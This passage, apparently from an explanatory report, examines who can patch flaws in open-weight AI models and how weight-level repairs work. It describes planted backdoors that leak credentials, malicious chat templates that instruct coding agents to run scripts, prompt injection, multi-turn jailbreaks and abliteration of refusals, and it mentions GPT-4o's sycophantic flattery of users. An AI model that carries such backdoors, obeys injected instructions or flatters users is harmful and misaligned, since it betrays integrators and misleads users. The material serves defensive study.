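# Who patches a vulnerability in an open-weight AI model

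## How software flaws are patched, and who holds an open-weight model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, as files that anyone can download. A language model consists mostly of these numbers, often many billions, plus a comparatively small program that uses them to turn a user's text into an answer. The term applies whether or not the developer also publishes its code and training data. Anyone who has the files can study the model, alter it, run it on their own machines and build it into a product. A closed-weight model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet.

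People find faults in both kinds of model after release, as they do in all software. For ordinary software, security professionals have spent decades developing a routine for handling faults. The routine relies on a vendor who can correct the product and a customer who will install the correction.

### The ordinary sequence

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a vulnerability privately tells the parties who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed delay. CERT Coordination Center's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes five roles in this process. The finder discovers the vulnerability. The reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, who makes or maintains the product. The deployer runs the product and has to install the fix. A coordinator, such as CERT Coordination Center, helps when a case involves many vendors or when a vendor does not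 respond.

When all goes well, the vendor checks the report, acknowledges it, tells the reporter how long a fix will take, and writes it. The reporter may test the fix. Until an agreed date, both keep the flaw private under what is called an embargo. The vendor may give the fix early to downstream vendors, companies whose own products contain the faulty component. On the agreed date, the vendor and reporter publish advisories that describe the problem and the remedy, usually with a CVE identifier, the standard public reference number for a single vulnerability. Deployers then install the fix.

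In late 2025, a flaw in React, a widely used code library for building websites, went through these steps in four days. Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, had found that a stranger could run commands without logging in on some servers that used React. According to React (2025), he reported the flaw on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such reports, and Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was working privately with hosting providers and other software projects. On 3 December it published the fix with a CVE identifier and a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

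Publishing the patch did not by itself protect anyone. Six other web-building tools included the vulnerable packages, and users of one of them, Next.js, had to pick the right update from a list of seven release lines. Some hosting providers had put temporary mitigations in place. A mitigation is a measure around the faulty artefact that makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful, while a patch changes the artefact itself to remove or reduce the flaw. React told its users not to rely on the mitigations and to install the patch at once. CERT-EU's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) repeated the advice a day later and extended it to any framework that integrates the packages.

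Attackers read advisories too, and *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) puts the first genuine public exploit at around 30 hours after disclosure. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, as reproduced in the public database GCVE, gave 12 December as the deadline for applying the vendor's measures or stopping use of the product. One day before that deadline, the team had to publish again. React (2025) lists two further vulnerabilities in the same component, and a third identifier for a case that the team's own staff had found still open. Users who had updated the week before had to update again.

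The CERT Coordination Center distinguishes between products and instances. A product is what a vendor releases, like a make and model of car. An instance is one deployment of it, like the particular car in a driveway. Coordinated disclosure repairs the product, but somebody still has to find each instance and install the fix.

### When one company runs the only copy

A company that runs its software as a service is both vendor and deployer, so customers have nothing to install. Aim Security, a firm that tests AI products, found an attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, send out a target's sensitive information without the target clicking on anything. Microsoft handled every step after the report. It issued an advisory for the vulnerability, which has a CVE identifier, and rated it critical. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft also told customers they didn't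 need to do anything, because it had already patched its own servers.

The model inside such a service is just as easy to replace. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of each conversation, late on Sunday, two days after the rollout, as a quick mitigation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's users did not have to install anything, and many presumably never knew about the change.

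A flaw is model behaviour that violates a stated or implied safety or security policy, whether or not anyone means harm. *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting system (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses the word in this broad way. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break a security property of a system, such as the secrecy of its data. The Copilot leak was a vulnerability, while GPT-4o's flattery, which involved no attack on ChatGPT, was only a flaw. The field uses these terms more loosely. Longpre and colleagues, for instance, define a vulnerability as any set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that it is the security profession's word for what safety engineers call a hazard.

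AI models have a kind of fault that ordinary software does not. To prevent harmful use, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, which puts the refusal into the weights, and add separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards and makes the model produce output they should have prevented.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that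 blocks requests of the reported kind. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the filter also blocks harmless programming tasks more often. The filter is a mitigation, since it leaves the weights unchanged, but it reached everyone because every request to the model passes through systems that Anthropic can change.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update but not the release of gpt-oss-120b. It could publish a better version or ask for the page to be taken down, but every copy already downloaded would keep working as before.

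### From the developer to the end user

Several parties usually handle an open-weight model before anyone uses it. The original developer trains the weights and uploads them to a hosting site. Other people download them and make derivatives. Fine-tuning, the most familiar method, continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions, which changes the weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the quantized version can run on a much cheaper machine.

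Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact (guidance summarised in Markovic, 2026, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*). A developer who tests a modified model only on its tasks will miss the weakened protections.

From there the model goes to serving companies, which run it on their own machines and sell access, and to integrators, which build it into a product or service. Some integrators buy access from a serving company, and others download the files and run the model in-house. Each party controls something different, and few know anyone beyond the parties they deal with directly.

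| Party | What it can change | Whom it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The files it publishes, now and in future versions | The hosting site; seldom the people who download |
| Hosting site | What it lists, labels or removes | Those who upload; some account holders who download |
| Maker of a derivative | The weights of that derivative | The parent model, by name; seldom its own downloaders |
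| Serving company | The copy on its own servers and the filters around it | Its customers |
| Integrator | Its product, and the weights if it runs its own copy | Its supplier or a download page; its own users |
| End user | Whether to update or keep using the product | The integrator |

The serving company is most like OpenAI or Anthropic, because it can change the model for all its customers by replacing one copy. It cannot fix the copies that integrators have downloaded themselves.

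Hosting sites have some control over future downloads, but not over copies people have already downloaded. They can scan uploads for dangerous files, take pages down, and offer cryptographic signatures, as NVIDIA does for the models in its own catalogue. A signature lets a downloader verify where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

The chain gets longer when developers build new models from existing ones. Cisco, which makes a tool for tracing where models come from, notes that some models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family start from the weights of Qwen, a family by the Chinese company Alibaba, while others start from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own weights. An integrator who picks a Nemotron model may therefore inherit a flaw that arose in Alibaba's training, despite having dealt only with NVIDIA.

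*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) tracks how far faulty files spread, starting from 16,977 models that Hugging Face's security scanner had flagged. Other developers had used 136 of them, or 0.8%, as the base for at least one fine-tuned model. Those 136 had 419 derivatives in total, and three of them accounted for 106. Some flagged models also run in Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts, where ordinary users use them directly. The figures cover only files that a scanner can flag, a narrower problem than bad behaviour in the weights. They also trace fine-tuning only on Hugging Face, so they omit, for example, a version that a hospital fine-tunes and keeps on its own servers.

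Any of these parties can also add a fault on purpose. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Markovic describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in a small open model using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the model as a coding assistant, it leaked a project's credentials once the trigger appeared. Many people also distribute adapters, which are small add-on files of extra weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without modifying the base weights. An integrator could therefore confirm that the base model matches what its developer published and still be running a compromised system.

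Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that when a model's lineage is unknown, the people responding to an incident cannot tell whether the problem began in the model, its parent or the fine-tuning. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, warned that both an original model and the models derived from it can spread without the developer's knowledge. A developer who corrects a model therefore has no list of users to send the new version to.

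The final integrator can fine-tune the model again, put its own filters in front of it or replace it. It may also have to build protections that a closed provider would have supplied. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that the integrator may have no indemnity, which is a provider's contractual promise to cover certain losses. Malicious users have the same freedom to change the model. Anyone who runs it can switch off the external filters, and the UK AI Security Institute says that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. Malicious users who do this will not install a patch that restores the safeguards.

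Asking who patches a vulnerability in an open-weight model therefore means asking who can repair it, who is told about it, who installs the fix, and who is obliged to do any of this by law, licence or contract. The original developer has the training data and the expertise to repair it, but anyone with the weights can try. Longpre and colleagues found that those who receive a report do not pass it on by default, so a finder whose discovery affects many systems has to notify each party separately. Each holder of a copy must learn that a fix exists and want it before installing it. One company mainly fills all four roles for a closed model, whereas for an open-weight model each role may fall to a different party and some roles may go unfilled.

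## Which flaws lie in the weights, and whom they harm

When a product built on an open-weight model misbehaves, the fault may lie in the weights, in the program that runs the model, or in one of the small files that developers publish alongside the weights. A flaw in the weights may be a by-product of training, or someone may have planted it. The location of the flaw determines what has to be replaced. For example, a new program will not fix a model that gives in to a persistent user, because that flaw is in the weights.

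### The program that runs the model

The free program llama.cpp runs open-weight models on ordinary computers. In November 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database listed a flaw in it with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reproduces the entry, the flaw is in a server component that accepts requests over a network. An attacker who can reach that component can, without logging in, write to memory that should be off limits, and so crash the server or run code on it.

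This is an ordinary programming error. The server is vulnerable whichever model it runs, and updating llama.cpp fixes the flaw without changing the weights. Underhill (2026) reported in *DEF CON 34* that researchers presented ten vulnerabilities in the same program at that year's DEF CON, a hacker conference. The usual process for patching software suits these flaws well because one project maintains the program and publishes numbered versions.

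### The files around the weights

A published model usually comes with configuration files and a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. Some model file formats are dangerous in themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the example of pickle, a Python format that can run an attacker's code when someone loads the model. Converting the model to a safer format removes that risk without changing what it has learned.

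Attackers have already used chat templates against real users. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. One attacker had uploaded two models and hidden, at the end of each file, a Windows program for taking over a computer. The software that runs the model never reads that part of the file. On 26 November 2026 the attacker rewrote both chat templates so that the models would begin their answers with a command for the user to run, which unpacked and started the hidden program. In the other campaign, a trigger phrase made the template insert a fake system instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script.

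The number of victims is uncertain, despite the title, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün notes. Anyone who downloaded the first attacker's models before 26 November received the hidden program without the command that starts it, and later users still had to run the command themselves. Düzgün publishes a free tool that rebuilds a clean file from an infected one and leaves the weights unchanged.

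Retraining the model would not help here, because the template would still add its instructions to the new model's input. NHI Mgmt Group's *Chat template backdoors expose a new AI supply chain risk* summarises laboratory tests by the security company Pillar Security on 18 models, in which poisoned templates cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15%. But a template is text, and Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* points out that anyone who reads one can spot the added logic. Templates can also contain safeguards. When Pillar Security combined a hardened template with a safety-focused system prompt, refusals of jailbreaks rose by an average of 12.5% across seven models.

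### What the model has learned

Jailbreaks work because a model that learns from examples to refuse acquires only a strong tendency to do so, which an unusual request may still get around.

Injected instructions exploit a related weakness. A model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An outsider can therefore put commands into an email or web page and wait for somebody's assistant to read it. The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot worked this way. Training can make a model less likely to obey such commands, and an integrator can also limit what the model can do when it obeys.

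Models also memorise some of their training data. NVIDIA describes attackers who work out whether a particular record was in the data, and others who get the model to reproduce it. A developer can train a new model without the record, but the old weights will still contain it. Models that write software also learn mistakes from their training code, and a programmer who accepts a faulty suggestion ends up with an ordinary vulnerability in their own program. Further training might make such suggestions rarer, but the programmer can correct the code without changing the model.

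NVIDIA, which publishes open-weight models itself, argues that most of this behaviour is not a vulnerability in the model and generally should not receive a CVE identifier. It compares the model to a database that answers every query it receives. If a website lets strangers send the database their own queries, the fault is in the website. In NVIDIA's view, a jailbroken model is likewise working as trained, and the application around it should have caught the attack.

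Yet attacks succeed much more often against some models than others, which suggests that training matters a great deal. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, compared eight open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Zhipu AI, using AI Validation, an automated testing tool that Cisco sells. Each model faced more than 1,000 prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models*. The tool sent one malicious message in single-turn attacks and continued the conversation in multi-turn attacks. A multi-turn attacker can open with harmless requests and slowly introduce more dangerous ones, adjusting to the model's replies, according to Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails*.

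The success rate of multi-turn attacks was lowest against Google's Gemma 3-1B-IT, at 25.86%, and highest against Mistral Large-2, at 92.78%. Cisco puts the multi-turn rates at two to ten times the single-turn rates. For Mistral Large-2 the gap was about 70 percentage points, so single-message attacks succeeded less than a quarter of the time. An integrator who tested it only with single messages would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable it was.

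Cisco thinks the gaps reflect how much safety work each developer does before release and how much it leaves to integrators. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it because the models differ greatly in size. Gemma 3-1B-IT, with about 1 billion weights, may have failed at some harmful tasks because it was not very capable. Cisco also sells the kind of protection it recommends. Tests in *MultiBreak* (2026) independently support the general pattern, since the advantage of multi-turn attacks grew with the number of turns.

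Closed models have the same weakness. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that when Cisco later tested 15 of them, multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* suggests that companies manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

More recent open-weight models can do much better. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on their resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, one of which adapts to the model's replies. Four models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family scored between 98.6 and 99.2 overall, slightly above Claude 4.5 and well above GPT-5, which scored 90.2. The smallest, with 4 billion weights, did almost as well as the largest, with 122 billion. These scores are not comparable with Cisco's, because the attacks were different, and a new attack could lower them. Still,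 they strongly suggest that jailbreaks are not purely the application's problem, since changing the weights can reduce this flaw a lot, even if nobody can show that it has gone.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is planted deliberately, unlike a tendency to repeat private data or write insecure code. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes how little data and money the company's researchers needed to make the coding assistant that leaked credentials. They started from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and trained it further on 625 examples of a coding assistant at work, a fifth of which they had doctored. The final run took about two and a half hours on one rented processor and cost about $8, and the whole experiment cost less than $50.

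The researchers ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The backdoor activated in all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger. The model did its job correctly in all 50 prompts without the trigger, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the backdoor. In a smaller model, doctoring 1% of the examples was enough to make the backdoor work at least 75% of the time. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE describes also planting backdoors in five open-weight models of different designs.

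ProjectDiscovery, which sells security testing, showed that an attack like this is cheap and can work from start to finish, but not that anyone has carried one out on a model in circulation. Its researchers attacked their own system, and the theft depended on an agent that could run commands and send data over the internet. A real attacker would also have to persuade integrators to download the altered model.

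In *BadEngram* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe investigated whether a backdoor could fit into one small part of a model. Some new models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values. The model uses short sequences of words in the input to look up entries in the table. A gate, a number between 0 and 1, then sets how strongly those entries affect the rest of the calculation. The researchers changed only the weights in this memory system.

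The researchers began with a tiny model of 14.2 million weights so that they could examine the mechanism in detail. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer 96.6% of the time with the trigger present, and 0.1% of the time on the same inputs without it. When the researchers restored the original memory values, the attack's success rate fell to 0.15%, even though the trigger was still in the input.

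Then they attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights released in August 2026. They altered 0.019% of the weights to make the model stop refusing harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. They made two versions, one for each of two standard collections of harmful requests. Each version took a few hours to make on a single high-end processor. On requests not used in training, the versions gave harmful answers 47.8% and 64.0% of the time with the trigger, and 0.9% and 0% of the time without it. One altered version scored 84% on simple factual questions, compared with 87% for the original.

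The backdoor often failed in the large model, and the researchers could trace its mechanism only in the tiny one. They say they wanted to show that the attack is possible, and they don't estimate how common it is. A backdoor that removes refusals may add little for people who download the model, since they can remove the refusals themselves. It is more useful against a product, where an outsider who knows the trigger could get past refusals that work on everyone else.

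An integrator can remove a backdoor completely by replacing the altered weights with a clean original, if one exists. For the altered Qwen file, that is the published version. Fogel and colleagues built a checker that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher, and it detected their altered version. It would not detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed the list. Someone would then have to find the backdoor without knowing its trigger and train it out.

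Testing the model on arrival may not be enough. In *Watch Your Steps* (2026), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues built models whose planted behaviour appears only after an integrator fine-tunes them on harmless data. Detection may improve, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several properties of backdoored models that could form the basis of a practical scanner.

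### Harm to integrators and misuse by holders

Whether a patch can help depends on whether the person holding the copy is a victim of the flaw or the one exploiting it.

| Flaw | Who exploits it | Who suffers | Does the holder of the copy want a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the serving program | An outsider who can reach the server | Whoever runs the server, and its users | Yes |
| Malicious template or file | Whoever altered the download | Whoever runs the model | Yes |
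| Backdoor that steals credentials | Whoever planted it | The integrator | Yes |
| Injected instructions | Whoever wrote the email or web page | The integrator and its users | Yes |
| Jailbreak of a product | A user of the product | The integrator, and anyone the output harms | Usually |
| Memorised personal data | Anyone who can question the model | The person whose data it is | It depends on the holder |
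| Removal of the model's refusals | The holder | Other people | No |

Abliteration, the best-known way to remove a model's refusals, finds the pattern in the weights that produces them and subtracts it. ProjectDiscovery says that Hugging Face hosts abliterated versions of most popular open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Alice, an AI safety company, counts thousands of altered models with millions of downloads.

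Not all of those downloads lead to harm, but some people plainly intend it. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that several people on X had used abliterated models to make pornography. It also describes a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls and was recommended Heretic, a tool for getting around a model's safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* because criminals increasingly use them to power malicious services.

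Releasing a corrected model doesn't stop these people, because they can keep using the old files or remove the refusals from the new ones. The targets of their scams can't protect themselves by updating, because they don't have a copy of the model.

The same weakness can be worth patching in one setting and not in another. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on an open-weight model and a customer finds a jailbreak. The bank controls the chatbot's copy of the model and wants the jailbreak to fail, so it has good reason to install a more resistant version. A customer who downloads the model controls their own copy, so they don't need the jailbreak and the bank's update doesn't affect them. A developer's fix can protect the bank and every other integrator that updates, but it can't limit what a determined person does with a copy they already have.

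Memorised data is harder to deal with, because even a conscientious integrator cannot protect the victim. If a model has memorised someone's medical record, the integrator can replace its own copy of the model, but anyone who has the old weights can keep trying to extract the record. NVIDIA's advice to monitor queries works only when the attacker must go through somebody else's application.

A holder can also be both a misuser and a victim. The two models in which Düzgün found a hidden remote-control program were uncensored versions, so people who downloaded them to avoid safeguards became targets. They would presumably welcome a clean file, as long as it did not restore the refusals.

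## How a flaw in the weights can be repaired

The React team wrote its fix within two days because the flaw was in particular lines of code, which a programmer could find and change. A language model has no such lines, because it works by turning text into numbers and multiplying them by a series of large tables of weights. During training, a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the weights until the output resembles the examples. The weights that let a persistent user overcome the model's refusals also help it write grammatical sentences, and no single weight is a mistake.

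Repairs are also hard to inspect. An engineer can read a software patch line by line before installing it, but a retrained model may differ from the old one in billions of numbers that a reader cannot interpret. Publishing the training data and code helps only a little. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), outsiders can verify the training of models with about 1 billion weights, which takes a lot of computing, but they cannot yet do so for the largest models. Users mostly have to judge a repair by testing how the model behaves.

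### A forecast from 2022

Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, predicted that this would change how people handle vulnerabilities. They described four differences from ordinary software:

1. Patches are harder to make. They often close only part of the hole, and they cost a lot of money or performance.
2. Many systems stay vulnerable for good. A complete fix may not exist, the vendor may find it too expensive or too damaging to performance, or a defence against one attack may make another easier.
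3. Users customise their models, so a flaw may exist in one copy and not in the next, and a single patch may not fit them all.
4. Published attack code is less useful to attackers, because attacks on models are unreliable outside the laboratory.

Their evidence for the first two points is now old. In a contest to protect image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, the winning defence, from 2019, cut accuracy from 79% to 62% and needed extra training on more than a billion images. Attackers could still fool it more than half the time. OpenAI learned of a bug affecting GPT-3, its 2020 language model, but decided that the bug did not justify correcting the training data and retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

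Of the four predictions, the one about attack code has proved the least accurate. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a real incident in which an attacker wrote instructions into the title of an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code. How accurate the other three have been depends on the method of repair.

### Training again from the start

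The most thorough repair is to correct the training data and train a new model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to dangerous knowledge by filtering the data before training. An attacker cannot recover text that a model was never trained on, and the paper reports that the resulting safeguards resist tampering.

Later training changes a model less deeply than earlier training. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. Those abilities remain, and a little more fine-tuning can bring them back.

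Retraining on filtered data suits flaws that come from identifiable data, such as a memorised medical record or a set of poisoned examples. It does less for jailbreaks, which don't come from any particular text. It also costs as much as making the original model, and usually only the original developer has the data. Filtering may remove material that honest users needed. Because retraining produces a new model, the maker of each derivative has to start again or find a way to transfer their changes to it.

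### Training the existing model further

Continuing to train the existing model is much cheaper. Each step changes the weights in the direction that most reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model behaves badly:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the step size. In adversarial training, developers also attack the model while it is learning and train it on the attacks that work best.

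Chen and colleagues, most of them at UC Berkeley, used adversarial training against injected instructions to repair models made by other organisations, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. For each of Llama's training examples, a second model proposed eight injections and a third scored how far each one misled Llama. The second model then refined the best of them, trying 240 injections over 30 rounds, and the researchers trained Llama on the strongest.

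They also changed the loss. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, used a standard loss that rewards the model for preferring a good answer to a bad one, while keeping it close to its old self so that it doesn't lose other abilities. But when an input contains an attack, the old self is precisely what the developer wants to get away from. The new loss instead refers to how the old model behaved on the same input before anyone inserted the attack:

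loss = −log σ( β log [π(good | attacked) / π₀(good | clean)] − β log [π(bad | attacked) / π₀(bad | clean)] )

In this formula, π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the unrepaired model gives it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The standard loss is the same, except that "attacked" replaces "clean".

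The researchers then tested Qwen on 80 tasks for an agent that uses software tools, allowing an attacker up to 800 attempts at each. The attacker hijacked the unprotected model in 81.3% of tasks, the version with Meta-SecAlign in 78.8%, and the version with the new training in 8.8%. The version with the new training did about as well as the original on nine benchmarks of ordinary ability.

The full procedure took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama. Chen and colleagues saved the attacks it produced and reused them to train the larger Qwen, which took seven hours on eight processors. Renting those would probably cost a few hundred dollars. The team has published the attacks, so others can use them to repair other models.

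These results contradict part of the 2022 forecast. A good repair can be made quickly and without losing 17 points of accuracy, although a defence for image classifiers is only loosely comparable. Lohn and Hoffman were right that repairs would be partial, since an attacker with enough attempts still succeeded in about one task in eleven.

The training also relies on a separate slot in the input for untrusted text, so an integrator who installs the new weights but keeps passing emails to the model in the old way would presumably get much less protection. The main tests leave out attacks computed from the weights, although anyone can compute these for an open-weight model. Chen and colleagues argue that such attacks produce unreadable text that a filter can catch, and they report some improvement against these attacks too. They did not try to stop jailbreaks.

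### Removing one behaviour

Further training can change weights throughout a model. For some flaws, researchers can isolate the responsible pattern and remove little else.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, do this for a backdoor whose trigger the defender already knows. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and record its activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, b, which roughly captures what the trigger adds to the model's internal state. They then edit the output weights W of the middle and later layers so that those layers can no longer write anything along b:

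new W = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The term bᵀW measures how much a layer writes along b, and the formula cancels it. Using b itself as u, the obvious choice, also weakens refusals because b overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, this raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, an example of Lohn and Hoffman's warning that fixing one vulnerability can create another. Kim and colleagues therefore set u to only the part of b that doesn't overlap with four refusal directions. With a further correction for side effects between layers, the rate of harmful answers rose by about 6 percentage points in the same test.

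The edit cut the average success rate of six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% in a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, and from 99.1% to 5.0% in a Qwen model of the same size. General ability fell by less than 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left the backdoors working more than 65% of the time in both models. The edit completely removed a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code. It did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests, because it is designed to protect refusals.

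This repair requires neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model, so an integrator could make it without the developer once somebody has discovered the trigger.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) describe a way to weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They found that backdoors with the same purpose shift a model's activations in similar ways, even when one trigger is a nonsense word and the other is Shakespearean style. So they plant a second backdoor with a trigger of their own choosing, then train the model on 200 examples to ignore that trigger. This also removes most of the unknown backdoor. In Llama-3.1-8B, a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests worked 83.8% of the time before the repair and 1.0% afterwards.

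The treatment didn't noticeably harm Llama's ordinary answers, but a Mistral model's answers got somewhat worse. The defender also has to guess what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do, because a dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that produced harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who knows about it and designs a backdoor to be unlike the dummy.

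Unlearning tries to remove knowledge and memorised text from the weights. In its simplest form, the developer reverses the training step by adding the gradient instead of subtracting it, which makes the unwanted text less likely with every step. Going too far damages everything else the model has learned, so developers have to balance forgetting against ordinary performance.

### Sending the repair as a small file

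A repaired model is still a download of many gigabytes. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the repair in a file that a vendor could send to customers between major releases. The file contains 50 artificial words, in the numerical form that the model uses for real ones, and the customer's software places them before every input. Training adjusts only these artificial words, first to steer the model towards a safer model's answers, and then to make it prefer those answers to its own. The vendor only needs to be able to query the safer model, which can come from another model family.

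For Llama-2-7B, the patch has about 200,000 parameters, or 0.003% of the model, and would fit in less than half a megabyte. It took 1.7 hours to train and reduced toxic output by 69%. A conventional adapter 200 times the size reduced toxic output by 73% but slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch.

The patches Arif and colleagues tested were harder to combine than software patches, which usually work on top of earlier fixes. With the toxicity patch alone, 43% of test prompts produced toxic output, but averaging it with a patch for gender bias brought the figure back to 100%. Training one patch on the two problems in turn worked better, at 58%, but still lost some of the first repair. A vendor would therefore have to retest every earlier fix whenever it added a new one. The patches also leave the weights unchanged, so they are strictly mitigations.

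Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, change the weights themselves, and they designed their patch for derivatives. The method is abliteration in reverse. They record a safe original model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, take the difference as a direction v, and compute a change to the weights:

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

Setting λ to 0.2 increases a layer's output along v by a fifth, whereas abliteration would reduce it to zero. For a model with 1 or 2 billion weights, finding v takes one or two minutes on a single older processor. Anyone can then add the same small file to any derivative of that model, or remove it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes the same reversal of abliteration.

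Han and Takahashi tested the patch on public models from Hugging Face. They measured how well the models resisted harmful requests and requests for help with cyberattacks, how willing they were to answer harmless questions, and their general ability. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.2 points out of 100 lower than that model, and the patch recovered 2.3 of those points. On harmful requests alone, the patch recovered more than the models had lost.

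Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B mostly had the opposite problem, as they had become much too quick to refuse harmless questions. A patch that strengthens refusals is poorly suited to fixing that. It still recovered about 36% of the average loss, but making these models safer came with a larger drop in usefulness.

A shared patch can help customised models, contrary to what Lohn and Hoffman feared, but the benefit is uneven. The tests used fixed prompts from the same collections as those used to build the patch, and Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch protects against attackers who adapt. They also warn that publishing such a patch could help attackers, who could subtract the same pattern.

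### Adding a correction to a derivative

A developer who has corrected a model could also publish the difference between the new and old weights. A derivative consists of the original weights plus the changes from fine-tuning, so its maker might simply add the published difference to the derivative's weights.

A developer can repair a flaw by changing a model's weights and publishing the difference. Suppose a model has just two weights, one for danger and one for medical content. It scores each request by multiplying the danger weight by how dangerous the request looks, multiplying the medical weight by how medical it looks, and adding the results. It refuses any request that scores 1 or more. A plainly dangerous request with no medical content counts as 1 for danger and 0 for medicine. The original danger weight is 0.8, so the request scores 0.8 and the model answers it. The developer raises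 the danger weight to 1.2, which raises the score to 1.2, and the model refuses. The developer then publishes the difference: add 0.4 to the danger weight and nothing to the medical weight.

| Model that receives the patch | Danger weight before | Danger weight after | Does it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Lightly fine-tuned derivative | 0.7 | 1.1 | Yes |
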